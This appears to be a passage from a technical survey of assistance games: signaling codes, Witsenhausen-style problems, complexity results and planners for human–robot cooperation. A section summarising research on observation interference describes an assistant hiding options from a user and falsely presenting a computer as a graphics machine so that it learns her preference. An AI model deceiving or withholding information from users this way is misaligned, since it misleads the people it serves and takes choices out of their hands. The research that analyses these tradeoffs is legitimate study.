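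Başar reports that linear rules remain optimal even if the human knows her own preference θ only with some Gaussian error, for example if she is unsure how much salt she likes. They also remain optimal if the assistant gets several noisy readings of her single action, for example from several cameras.

Extra information on the assistant's side can make the best code more complicated. Suppose the assistant has a clue about θ that the human can't see, such as a record of what she bought last month. Akyol and colleagues found that linear rules are then strictly worse than the best ones, even if every variable is Gaussian. Under the best rules they computed, she uses the same action for several separate ranges of preference, and the assistant uses its clue to tell which range she means.

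### Many preferences, one action

The result also holds only if the signal has at least as many dimensions as the preference. If a person's tastes for salt and chili are independent and equally variable, and the robot sees both amounts equally well, she can exaggerate each one separately and the same proof applies. But equal numbers of dimensions aren't always enough. Başar notes that linear rules need not be optimal when preferences and actions have several components, which may differ in how much they vary or how clearly the assistant sees them.

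The loss can be very large when the human must convey two preferences with one action. A linear rule adds the preferences with fixed weights, so the assistant learns about one combination of salt and chili and nothing about the combination at right angles to it. Even if the assistant reads the action perfectly, the average squared error per preference is half the original variance.

Akyol and colleagues did far better with a spiral-shaped code. The spiral winds through a plane in which each point stands for a pair of preferences. The sender finds the point on the spiral nearest to her preferences and signals how far along the spiral it lies. The receiver reads that distance and takes the corresponding point as the estimate. A small reading error moves the estimate slightly along the spiral, and the gap between neighboring turns limits how far the spiral can be from her true preferences.

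With preferences of variance 1 and a signal 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, the error per preference was 0.0115. Linear rules achieve 0.5, and no rule can get below 0.01, by an information-theoretic limit. The best spiral depends on the noise. A more powerful signal allows a longer curve with tighter turns, but if the turns are too tight, she has to use distances that the receiver can't tell apart.

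As in Witsenhausen's problem, if the sender and receiver start with linear rules and take turns improving them, the rules stay linear, so the error can't fall below 0.5. Akyol and colleagues therefore started their search from a known spiral code. They found that much of the improvement over earlier spiral codes came from changing only the receiver's rule, which suggests that an assistant can gain a lot by interpreting a fixed human code well.

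A person is unlikely to compute a spiral while cooking, and she has less freedom to use one if her action must also be useful. It may be easier to give her a second control for showing how much she likes chili.

### Planning for the worst case

Changing how the pair evaluates the cost can make linear rules optimal even for matching. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, replaced the average cost with a worst-case ratio,

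[*k*²(*v* − θ)² + (*u* − *v*)²] / [(θ/σ)² + *w*²],

where an adversary may choose any θ and *w* that are not both zero. The pair wants to keep the largest value of this ratio as small as possible. Rotkowitz proved that linear rules achieve this for all values of *k* and σ.

The adversary can defeat any code by choosing *w* = −*v*, so that the assistant reads 0. The assistant must respond to 0 with 0, or the ratio would have no upper limit when θ and *w* are tiny. It therefore misses by *v*, and the ratio becomes

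[*k*²(*v* − θ)² + *v*²] / [(θ/σ)² + *v*²].

No rule can guarantee a ratio below the minimum of this expression, and the best linear rules guarantee that minimum. With σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the human multiplies her preference by 0.18 and the ratio never exceeds 0.82. If she rounds to ±4 instead, the ratio has no upper limit, because she moves by 4 even when θ and *w* are almost zero.

Rotkowitz (2008) points out in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality* that worst-case criteria can also have the opposite effect. Under a different worst-case criterion, a nonlinear rule can beat every linear one even when a single controller has all the information.

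Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, object that dividing by the size of the disturbances hides the actual cost, and that allowing errors of any size gives the adversary too much power, since engineers usually know roughly how large the errors are. They kept the worst case but removed the division and limited the camera's error to less than √3. The only linear rules with a finite worst-case cost are then *v* = θ and *u* = *y*, which miss by up to √3, for a cost of up to 3. If the human instead rounds to levels 2√3 apart, she never moves by more than √3 and the assistant never confuses two levels, so the cost is at most 3*k*². With *k* = 0.2, that is 0.12, or 1/25 of the linear rules' worst-case cost.

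## How hard it is to compute the best code

The picture-hanging problems are difficult partly because heights are continuous and the camera is noisy. Suppose instead that the human has finitely many possible preferences and actions, the assistant sees her action perfectly, and each acts once. A computer can then find the best code by trying every joint policy, but no method is fast in every case unless P equals NP. This difficulty is separate from getting the two parties to agree on a code, because a planner who chose both parties' rules would still face it.

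### Counting joint policies

A game with *N* preferences, *M*<sub>H</sub> human actions and *M*<sub>A</sub> assistant actions has *M*<sub>H</sub><sup>*N*</sup> × *M*<sub>A</sub><sup>*M*<sub>H</sub></sup> joint policies.

A computer can skip most pairs of rules. Once the assistant's rule is fixed, the computer can easily find the human's best rule by choosing the action with the highest payoff for each preference. It therefore only has to try the assistant's *M*<sub>A</sub><sup>*M*<sub>H</sub></sup> possible rules.

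| Preferences | Human actions | Assistant actions | Joint policies | Assistant's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | about 10<sup>307</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | about 10<sup>1361</sup> | 10<sup>60</sup> |

If the human has only two actions, the best code is easy to compute, even with a thousand preferences. Each additional action needs its own response, which multiplies the number of rules by *M*<sub>A</sub>.

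### Satisfying as many preferences as possible

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the best code is NP-hard. They showed that any algorithm for it would also solve maximum coverage, a well-known NP-hard problem in which the task is to pick *k* sets from a list so that together they contain as many elements as possible. A city faces this problem when it chooses sites for *k* fire stations so that as many houses as possible are near one.

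The proof turns each coverage problem into an assistance game:

| Maximum coverage | Assistance game |
|---|---|
| An element | One of several equally likely preferences |
| A set | An assistant action, which satisfies the preferences in the set |
| The number of sets one may pick | The number of human actions |
| The share of elements covered | The expected payoff |

The payoff is 1 if the assistant's action satisfies the human's preference and 0 otherwise, whatever the human did. An assistant that can see only *k* different human actions can give at most *k* different responses, so choosing its rule amounts to picking *k* sets. If one of those responses satisfies the human, she takes the action that triggers it. The best code therefore satisfies exactly as many preferences as the best *k* sets cover.

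For example, suppose a cook wants one of six equally likely dishes, and a robot can bring one of three trays of ingredients. The large tray is enough for dishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, the green tray for 1, 2 and 5, and the red tray for 3, 4 and 6. The cook puts out either a bowl or a plate, which makes no difference to the meal, and the robot then brings a tray.

| Trays the robot uses | Dishes they can make | Expected payoff |
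|---|---|---|
| Large and green | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.83 |
| Large and red | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.83 |
| Green and red | All six | 1 |

A greedy method starts with the tray that makes the most dishes and then adds the one that contributes the most new dishes. It chooses the large tray first, and then either of the other two adds only one dish. The best code uses the green and red trays without the large one. The cook puts out the bowl for dishes 1, 2 and 5 and the plate for 3, 4 and 6, and the robot brings the green tray when it sees the bowl and the red tray when it sees the plate.

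A pair that improves one rule at a time can also stop at five dishes. Suppose the robot brings the large tray for a bowl and the green tray for a plate, while the cook uses the bowl for dishes 1 to 4 and the plate for 5 and 6. Neither can raise the payoff by changing alone. They could raise it together if the cook started using the plate for dishes 1 and 2 and the bowl for dish 6, because the robot would then do better to bring the red tray for a bowl. But her change doesn't raise the payoff until the robot responds, so she has no immediate reason to make it.

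### How close a fast algorithm can get

An algorithm that can't always find the best code might still guarantee one nearly as good. For maximum coverage, Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/*e* of the best coverage, or about 63.2 percent. It is NP-hard even to distinguish problems in which *k* sets cover everything from problems in which no *k* sets cover much more than 63.2 percent.

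The conversion to an assistance game preserves payoffs exactly, so the same limit applies to codes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the limit still applies if the algorithm may return randomized rules. It also applies to pairs that learn a code over many rounds, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

In coverage games, the greedy method reaches this limit. At every step, at least one of the *k* sets in the best solution would add 1/*k* or more of the current shortfall from the best total, and the greedy method picks a set that adds at least as much. After *k* steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the best total. This bound is 25 percent with two human actions and 35 percent with ten, and it approaches 1/*e*, or 36.8 percent, as the number of actions grows.

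A guarantee of 63 percent may not be very useful, because an algorithm could meet it in the left/right game by returning a joint policy in which the human never signals. If the game's payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, silence yields 0.64 and the best codes yield 0.86, so silence achieves 75 percent of the best payoff.

### Scarce signals and the double role of actions

The cook's choice of a bowl or a plate is only a message, so this proof doesn't depend on the double role of actions. The problem is hard because she has fewer messages than the robot has useful responses. If she could also put out a cup, she could signal exactly which tray she wanted, and the best code would be obvious. In general, when signaling doesn't affect the payoff, the problem is trivial if there are at least as many signals as preferences or at least as many signals as responses.

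A shortage of signals doesn't always make the problem hard. If every preference needs a different response and a correct response is always worth the same, the best code serves the *k* most likely preferences. The tray problem is harder because the trays overlap, so each tray's value depends on which other tray the robot uses.

The double role can make the best code hard to find even when the human has plenty of actions. Suppose the cook hands the robot one vegetable, and the robot either chops it or leaves it whole. Each dish works with any one of three prepared vegetables, such as a chopped onion, a whole carrot or a chopped leek. If the vegetable were only a message, two vegetables would be enough, one for "chop" and one for "leave whole". But the vegetable also goes into the dish, so the robot needs a rule for every vegetable, and a rule that suits one dish may not work for another.

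Deciding whether some set of rules makes every dish possible is the same as solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. 3-SAT asks whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a second list is met. Each condition can be met in up to three ways, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The vegetables correspond to the variables, chopping or not chopping to true or false, and the dishes to the conditions. The problem remains NP-hard when there are more vegetables than dishes, since some of the vegetables may be useless.

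With *n* vegetables, a computer could try all 2<sup>*n*</sup> of the robot's rules. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. The new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Finding the best code is still NP-hard, but a standard reason to expect fully exponential running times no longer holds.

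The double role doesn't lower the fraction that a fast algorithm can guarantee, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have an algorithm that reaches 1 − 1/*e* even when the human's actions affect the payoff. But when actions affect the payoff, having many of them may not make the problem easy. A human who can signal without affecting the payoff needs only enough signals, whereas a cook with a hundred vegetables may have only a few that suit her dish.

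### Earlier results on teams

Control theorists had found similar difficulties decades earlier. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that team problems are NP-hard in general. *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) later described a static team problem in which two people each see a number and choose from a short list of decisions, and a table gives the resulting penalty. Although neither person can signal, the problem is NP-complete even if each has only three possible decisions. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), it is already NP-hard when one person has two possible decisions and the other has three.

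Map coloring shows why computing the best code is hard. Suppose an examiner tells each of two people the name of a country, and each replies with one of three colors. They lose a point if they give different colors for the same country or the same color for two neighboring countries. Each answer is simple, but to be sure of never losing a point, their answers must fit together into a coloring of the whole map in which no neighbors share a color. Deciding whether three colors are enough for this is NP-complete.

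Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. In this version, the person's preferred heights and the camera's errors are whole numbers, and their probabilities are part of the input. The two researchers point out that minimum-distortion quantization, a related problem from data compression, is NP-complete too. The task is to represent many values by a limited number of stand-ins with as little error as possible, much as a human with few actions has to represent many preferences.

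Even an approximate answer to the discrete Witsenhausen problem can be hard to find. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) constructs cases with *n* possible preferred heights and at most *n*² possible camera errors. In these cases, for any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a rule whose cost is within a factor of *n*<sup>2−ε</sup> of the best.

The proof also uses coloring, this time of a network of points. Each preferred height stands for a point, and the distance the person moves the picture stands for that point's color. The camera's errors are chosen so that two heights whose points are linked can produce the same reading if she moves the picture the same distance for both. The penalty for the assistant's mistakes is so large that she has to move the picture different distances for linked heights. Keeping those distances small is as hard as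 coloring the network with few colors.

This is a much worse result than the 63 percent limit for codes, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, because a small absolute loss can be a huge multiple of the best cost when that cost is close to zero. Olshevsky also notes that such results imply nothing about Witsenhausen's original Gaussian problem, where rounding comes within a constant factor of the optimum.

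Smooth costs and continuous actions don't make team problems easy in general either. A single decision maker can often solve a problem approximately by laying a grid over the possible actions, in time that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm of this kind can solve the static team problem within one polynomial time limit for all costs that never change abruptly.

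### Planning over many steps

Teams that act repeatedly face a much larger search, because each member's rule has to cover every sequence of observations that member might have made. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a formula for the number of such rules. Over ten steps, with two possible observations and two actions per step, a member has to plan for 1,023 sequences and therefore has 2<sup>1023</sup> possible rules. Two members have about 10<sup>616</sup> possible pairs of rules.

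*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, compares teams with single decision makers when there are fewer steps than states.

| Who decides | What they see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One decision maker | The whole state | Polynomial time |
| One decision maker | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two decision makers | Different parts of the state | NEXP-complete |

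PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is like NP, except that the proposed proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. P is provably different from NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the two-person problem, even if P equals NP.

Bernstein and colleagues proved this with a puzzle about tiling a huge board. Two agents each receive the location of one square, one random binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the pair loses points if their tiles break the rules for neighboring squares. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire board. Forty digits are enough to specify any of about a trillion squares, so a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan.

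The problem is easier if neither person's actions affect what the other sees or the part of the world the other deals with. If the two together can also see the whole state, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* shows that the problem is NP-complete. Each person's rule then needs only their latest observation instead of their entire history.

An assistance game doesn't have this independence, since the assistant watches the human, but the only private information is θ, which the human knows and which never changes. With 100 world states and ten possible preferences, there are only 1,000 combinations to track, however long the game lasts. If each party instead received one of two private signals at every step, there would be about a trillion pairs of private histories after 20 steps.

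Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn an assistance game into a problem for a single planner who sees only part of the state, which is why the game is closer to the PSPACE case than to the NEXP one. The planner has far more options at each step than an ordinary decision maker, because it must choose an action for every preference the human might have, plus one for the assistant. With ten preferences and ten actions each, that makes 10<sup>11</sup> options per step. A computer can try them one at a time and reuse the same memory, so polynomial memory is still enough when the number of steps is limited in this way, but the search may take extremely long. The simplification also depends on the assistant having no private information. If the robot's camera keeps recording things that the cook can't see, both of them have growing private histories, and the planner's 1,000 combinations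 are no longer enough.

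## Replacing two decision makers with one planner

A general method for teams allows a single planner to solve an assistance game. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to replace several decision makers with one who plans for all of them using only the information they have in common. In an assistance game, this planner has a huge number of options at each step. A later refinement cuts that number drastically, but the problem is still hard, and the refinement requires that the assistant have no private information.

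### A coordinator who issues rules

The planner is an imaginary coordinator that has only the team's common information. Because it doesn't know which dish the cook wants, it gives her a prescription, a rule that names an action for each thing she might privately know, such as "add spinach if you want salad and wait if you want soup". The robot has no private information in the standard model, so its prescription is a single action, such as "toast the bread".

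Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two people who each choose one of two actions. Both see the same yes-or-no signal, and each also sees a private one. A rule assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals, so each person has 16 possible rules and the pair has 256 joint policies. The coordinator sees the common signal first, then gives each person a prescription that maps their private signal to an action. Each person has four possible prescriptions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each value of the common signal, or 32 in total.

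Nobody has to play the coordinator in practice. Its choices depend only on common information, so once the two people have agreed on a strategy for it, each can work out the prescriptions alone. Every joint policy corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so the coordinator's best strategy gives the team its best joint policy.

Over several steps, the coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision maker who can't see the whole state:

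- The hidden state is the state of the world plus everyone's private information.
- The coordinator's action is a set of prescriptions.
- Its observation is whatever becomes common information next.

A decision maker in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief about the hidden state. In an assistance game, the coordinator updates that belief by Bayes' rule. It always knows which decision rule the human is following because it issued the prescription.

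Improving one member's rule at a time can't show that beliefs are enough. If the robot's rule depends on the whole shared history, the cook may also need that history to predict what the robot will do. The cook and the robot can safely ignore the history only if both of them do.

The method helps only to the extent that the members have common information. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out that many teams lack it. The method suits a standard assistance game well because everything except θ is common information.

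### One planner for an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this method to turn an assistance game into a problem for one planner. The method follows from their proof that some optimal joint policy depends only on the current world state, the assistant's belief and θ.

The drawback is the number of options. At each step, the coordinator has

|*A*<sub>H</sub>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> × |*A*<sub>A</sub>|

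possibilities. With five actions each and ten preferences, that is 5<sup>10</sup> × 5, or about 49 million. Every additional preference multiplies it by five.

In the left/right game, the coordinator has only four prescriptions for the human. It evaluates each one together with the assistant's best response, so it compares 0.5 for "always left" with 0.8 for either code and can't get stuck on a prescription that reveals nothing about the goal.

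The two codes are still equally good, so a human and an assistant who each run their own planner may choose different ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes someone can program both parties, which is impossible with a person. They suggest that the solutions might still help train people to be better teachers.

### Finding the human's reply for each preference

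Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that once the planner has fixed the assistant's plan, it can find the human's best action for each preference separately. It therefore doesn't have to try every rule that maps her preferences to actions.

A plan for the assistant consists of its next action and a follow-up plan for each action the human might take. For example, a robot might prepare meat now, then bread if the cook prepares bread, or tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes. The calculation works backward from the last step:

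1. For each plan that could cover the remaining steps, store the payoff it will bring in every world state *s* and for every preference θ. Call these values α(*s*, θ).
2. Go back one step. Build a candidate plan from an assistant action *a*<sub>A</sub> and a stored follow-up plan for each human action *a*<sub>H</sub>.
3. For one state and one preference, calculate what each human action would lead to, using the values of the follow-up plan it triggers:
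 *Q*(*a*<sub>H</sub>) = Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>) α<sub>*a*<sub>H</sub></sub>(*s*′, θ).
4. Take the largest of these values, because a human who knows θ will choose that action. The candidate plan's value is *R*(*s*; θ) + γ max *Q*(*a*<sub>H</sub>), if the immediate payoff depends only on the state and θ.
5. Repeat this for every state and preference, discard plans that aren't best for any belief, and go back another step.
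6. At the start of the game, average each plan's values over the prior and choose the plan with the highest average.

Step 4 removes the exponential factor. With ten preferences and five human actions, the planner makes 50 evaluations per candidate plan and world state instead of considering 5<sup>10</sup> rules for the human. It now chooses among only the assistant's five actions at each step, down from 49 million options. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

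The left/right game needs only one round of this calculation:

| Assistant's plan | Her best action if she wants A | Her best action if she wants B | Payoff for A | Payoff for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve A | left | left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A after left, B after right | left | right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B after left, A after right | right | left | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always serve B | left | left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

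In a one-round game, this is the shortcut of fixing the assistant's rule and then finding the human's best rule in response. It doesn't contradict the proof that finding the best code is NP-hard, because the planner still has to search through the assistant's plans. If the human and the assistant each have five actions, there are 5 plans for the last step, 15,625 for the last two and about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> for the last three, before the planner discards any.

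### What the human has to know

Malik and colleagues use the standard model, in which the human and the assistant act at the same time. The human's best action may depend on the assistant's current action, so she has to predict it. She can do this because the assistant has no private information and follows a deterministic plan that she knows. If she sees the assistant move first, she doesn't have to predict its action, but she still has to know how it will respond to hers.

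The order of moves matters more when the human moves first, as in the version by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. The plans in the table above also assume this order. If the human and the assistant moved at the same time and the game then ended, her action would come too late to inform the assistant.

Malik and colleagues also give a version for a human who sometimes chooses imperfectly. It replaces the maximum in step 4 with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. Those probabilities must depend on the values *Q*, which reflect the assistant's later responses. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(β*Q*). Better actions are more likely, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

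### How much the faster update helps

Malik and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooking. At each step, the human and the robot could each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earned 1 for completing the recipe that the human wanted and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients, exact planning took the following times:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | New update |
|---|---|---|
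| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard update hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Adding ingredients slowed both methods much more than adding recipes did. That fits how the number of plans grows, since each ingredient gives both parties another action.

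The new update also improved approximate planners. Point-based value iteration, which plans only for a sample of beliefs, scored 0 after an hour on a problem with five ingredients. With the new update, it reached the maximum of 0.9025, even with seven ingredients. A second planner, POMCP, samples possible futures at random. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the new update raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.63, although scores varied widely between runs. The largest cooking problem the researchers solved had about 10<sup>10</sup> states.

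Another experiment used a simulated Mars rover on a five-by-five grid with four rocks. A scientist who knew which rocks were valuable steered the rover for part of the day, and it acted alone for the rest. Within two hours, the new method solved a version in which the scientist and the rover made two moves each. The other planners ran out of memory once the rover could make more than one move on its own.

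The solutions included implicit signaling. In one case the cook wanted either a sandwich, made from one unit of meat and two of bread, or a soup, made from one unit each of meat and bread and two of tomatoes. The robot started with the meat. A cook who wanted soup prepared tomatoes, and one who wanted a sandwich did nothing, because soup also needs bread and the robot might have misunderstood her if she had prepared some.

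With three ingredients, the optimal pairs always made the right dish. When the simulated human ignored the robot and the robot interpreted her actions on that assumption, they failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then mixed different humans with robots trained to expect different behavior. Pedagogic humans, who chose their actions partly to teach, succeeded 94 percent of the time on average, and 91 percent if they made random mistakes. Humans who ignored the robot's learning succeeded 70 percent of the time, or 41 percent with mistakes. The robot's expectations mattered less. Three of the four kinds of robot averaged about 76 percent, and the fourth averaged 66 percent.

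### Two kinds of convexity

Let *p* be the probability that the human in the left/right game wants B. The payoffs in the table give the four plans expected payoffs of 1 − *p*, 1 − 0.4*p*, 0.6 + 0.4*p* and *p*. The best achievable expected payoff is the highest of these four lines at each *p*. It falls from 1 at *p* = 0 to 0.8 at *p* = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at *p* = 1.

The highest of several straight lines forms a convex curve. A planner can therefore store the best payoff for every belief as a finite list of plans. Convexity also means that a hint both parties see can't lower the best expected payoff.

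The search for a joint policy is still not convex. The curve shows how the best payoff changes with the belief, with the planner choosing a new plan at each point. The earlier expression 0.8 − 2*t*(1 − *t*) holds the belief at 0.5 and shows how the payoff changes as the two parties independently move from one code to the other. Both curves dip in the middle, but only the second dip can trap a pair looking for a better code, because the pair controls its code but not the prior.

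### Planning over beliefs

Even with the faster update, the planner must handle a continuous range of beliefs. With ten preferences, a belief has nine independent components. Rounding every probability to the nearest tenth gives a grid of 92,378 points, and rounding to the nearest hundredth gives about 4 trillion.

Point-based planners try to cover only the beliefs that can arise. Malik and colleagues prove that the error of their version is at most

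(*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>) ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one, adding up the differences over all preferences. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.95, the error is at most 400ε. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the samples would have to come within 0.00025 of every reachable belief. That is a worst-case bound, and planners often do much better, but it shows why guarantees are expensive.

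The planner also can't calculate in advance how the assistant's belief will change. How an observed action changes the belief depends on the human's rule for choosing actions, her best rule depends on how the assistant will respond later, and the assistant's best response depends on its belief. The backward calculation avoids this circularity by fixing the later responses first. A planner that searches forward has to keep revising its estimate of her rule as its estimates of the best responses improve, which also changes the beliefs it predicts.

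Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that, despite the exponential saving, planning over beliefs is still too slow for an assistant to do while working with someone. *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (2023) makes the same point about teams in general, since the conversion still leaves a POMDP to solve.

### When the human doesn't know everything either

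*Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) drops the assumption, used so far, that the human knows the entire state. Neither party sees the whole state, but one of them sees everything the other sees and does. In the kitchen, neither the cook nor the robot may know whether the stock has gone bad. The cook can taste it and read the robot's thermometer, but the robot can't taste.

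They prove that neither party needs the full history. The cook can act on her belief about the state, and the robot on its belief about her belief. If she is sure of the state, as in the standard model, the robot's belief about her belief becomes a belief about the state. One could also model a cook who is still discovering what she likes by treating θ as part of what she is uncertain about.

The best payoff is again convex, but now in the robot's belief about her belief. If the planner tracks only the best joint policy found so far, the payoff is linear, so the planner can choose her action separately for each of her possible beliefs. This extends the reduction in computation that Malik and colleagues found, and each update takes only polynomial time.

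The number of updates can still grow exponentially, because the planner stores values for the robot's possible histories. Xie and colleagues therefore kept only the most recent steps of each history. On a ten-step version of the tiger benchmark, their fast planner found the best score in 2.3 seconds when it kept seven steps, while a version with slower updates took 491.5 seconds. When the fast planner kept too few steps, it became unreliable, and its lower bound on the best score sometimes exceeded its upper bound.

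### When the assistant has private information

If the assistant also knows something the human doesn't, the coordinator has to give it a rule rather than a single action. Suppose the robot's camera privately records one of two readings at each step. After five steps, there are 32 possible histories. The rule for the next step must assign one of five actions to each history, so the coordinator has 5<sup>32</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, rules to choose from. The update by Malik and colleagues requires the cook to calculate exactly what the robot will do, but the cook can't do this without seeing the camera's readings.

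Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this case and note that such games are as general as any two-member team problem. Finding even a locally optimal joint policy for those team problems is NP-hard, according to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) proves that finding the best joint policy remains NP-hard even if the members share everything one step later, because in a one-step game the information arrives too late.

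Private information also gives the assistant a reason to signal, and sometimes it can signal only by hiding something. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the payoff but give her strictly more information. In their example, a user wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. She asks for a list of available versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever she picks will work.

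A user who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible, although someone who didn't know the policy would learn less from it than from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal joint policy never makes the human less informed, provided she takes the assistant's whole policy into account. They also prove that the assistant never needs to take an interfering action if it has no private information and the human plays her part of the optimal joint policy.

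The human may not do that. In another example, a user chooses between two computers, and the assistant later chooses one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is optimized for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. If both computers are the ordinary kind, her choice reveals only her brand preference. The assistant can learn more by falsely showing one of them as a graphics machine. She could make this deception unnecessary by using a code, such as choosing the first computer if she generally prefers graphics machines, but she would have to ignore her preference between the two.

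An assistant may also withhold details because people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A summary names the better setting without giving its value, so the user expects that setting to be worth 4. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the full details. With the details, she chooses the better setting slightly more often when it is worth 7, but much less often when it is worth 1.

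Emmons and colleagues measured the tradeoff in a simulation with five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw the first number for every product, the assistant saw the second for some of them, and the assistant could hide products before the human chose. When the assistant had seen none of the second numbers, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more second numbers it had seen, the more products it was worth hiding, though hiding too many made too little use of what the human knew. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her.

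If the human and the assistant can communicate well enough in both directions, the assistant has no need to hide anything from a human who chooses without mistakes. If they share all their private information, a single planner can again treat the game as an ordinary POMDP. But Emmons and colleagues caution that communicating takes a person time and effort, and that people and assistants sometimes can't understand each other.

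## Games in which signaling costs the human nothing

Even the faster planners for assistance games have to consider a vast number of plans and beliefs. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games that can be solved without this search. In these games, the human can reveal her preference through an action that is as good for the task as any other, and a short calculation finds an optimal joint policy.

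### Two shapes and an inference ceiling

In one example, a human and an assistant are building one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already in place. The human adds a third and then the assistant adds the fourth, each either at the side or on top. Shape 1 needs both new blocks at the side. Shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct placement earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

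| Human, then assistant | Payoff for shape 1 | Payoff for shape 2 |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

A human who ignores the assistant always chooses the side for shape 1. For shape 2 both placements are equally good, so suppose she tosses a coin. A literal assistant, which assumes she behaves this way, starts with a probability *b* that she wants shape 1. When it sees her put a block at the side, that probability rises to

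*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

The belief can't go any higher than this, even if the human never makes a mistake, because a human who wanted shape 2 would have done the same thing half the time.

If *b* is 0.2, the ceiling is one third. The assistant still thinks shape 2 is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If the human had put her block on top, the assistant would have been sure of shape 2 and put its own at the side. She gets shape 2 whatever she does, and this happens whenever *b* is below one third. Neither party can improve the outcome alone, so their strategies are person-by-person optimal, with an average payoff of 1.6, although 2 is possible.

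More generally, suppose one preference has *k* equally good actions, a rival preference has *m*, and the observed action is good for both. If their prior probabilities are *b* and *b*′, the assistant's belief in the first can be at most *mb*/(*mb* + *kb*′). If *k* and *m* are equal, the action doesn't change the assistant's belief.

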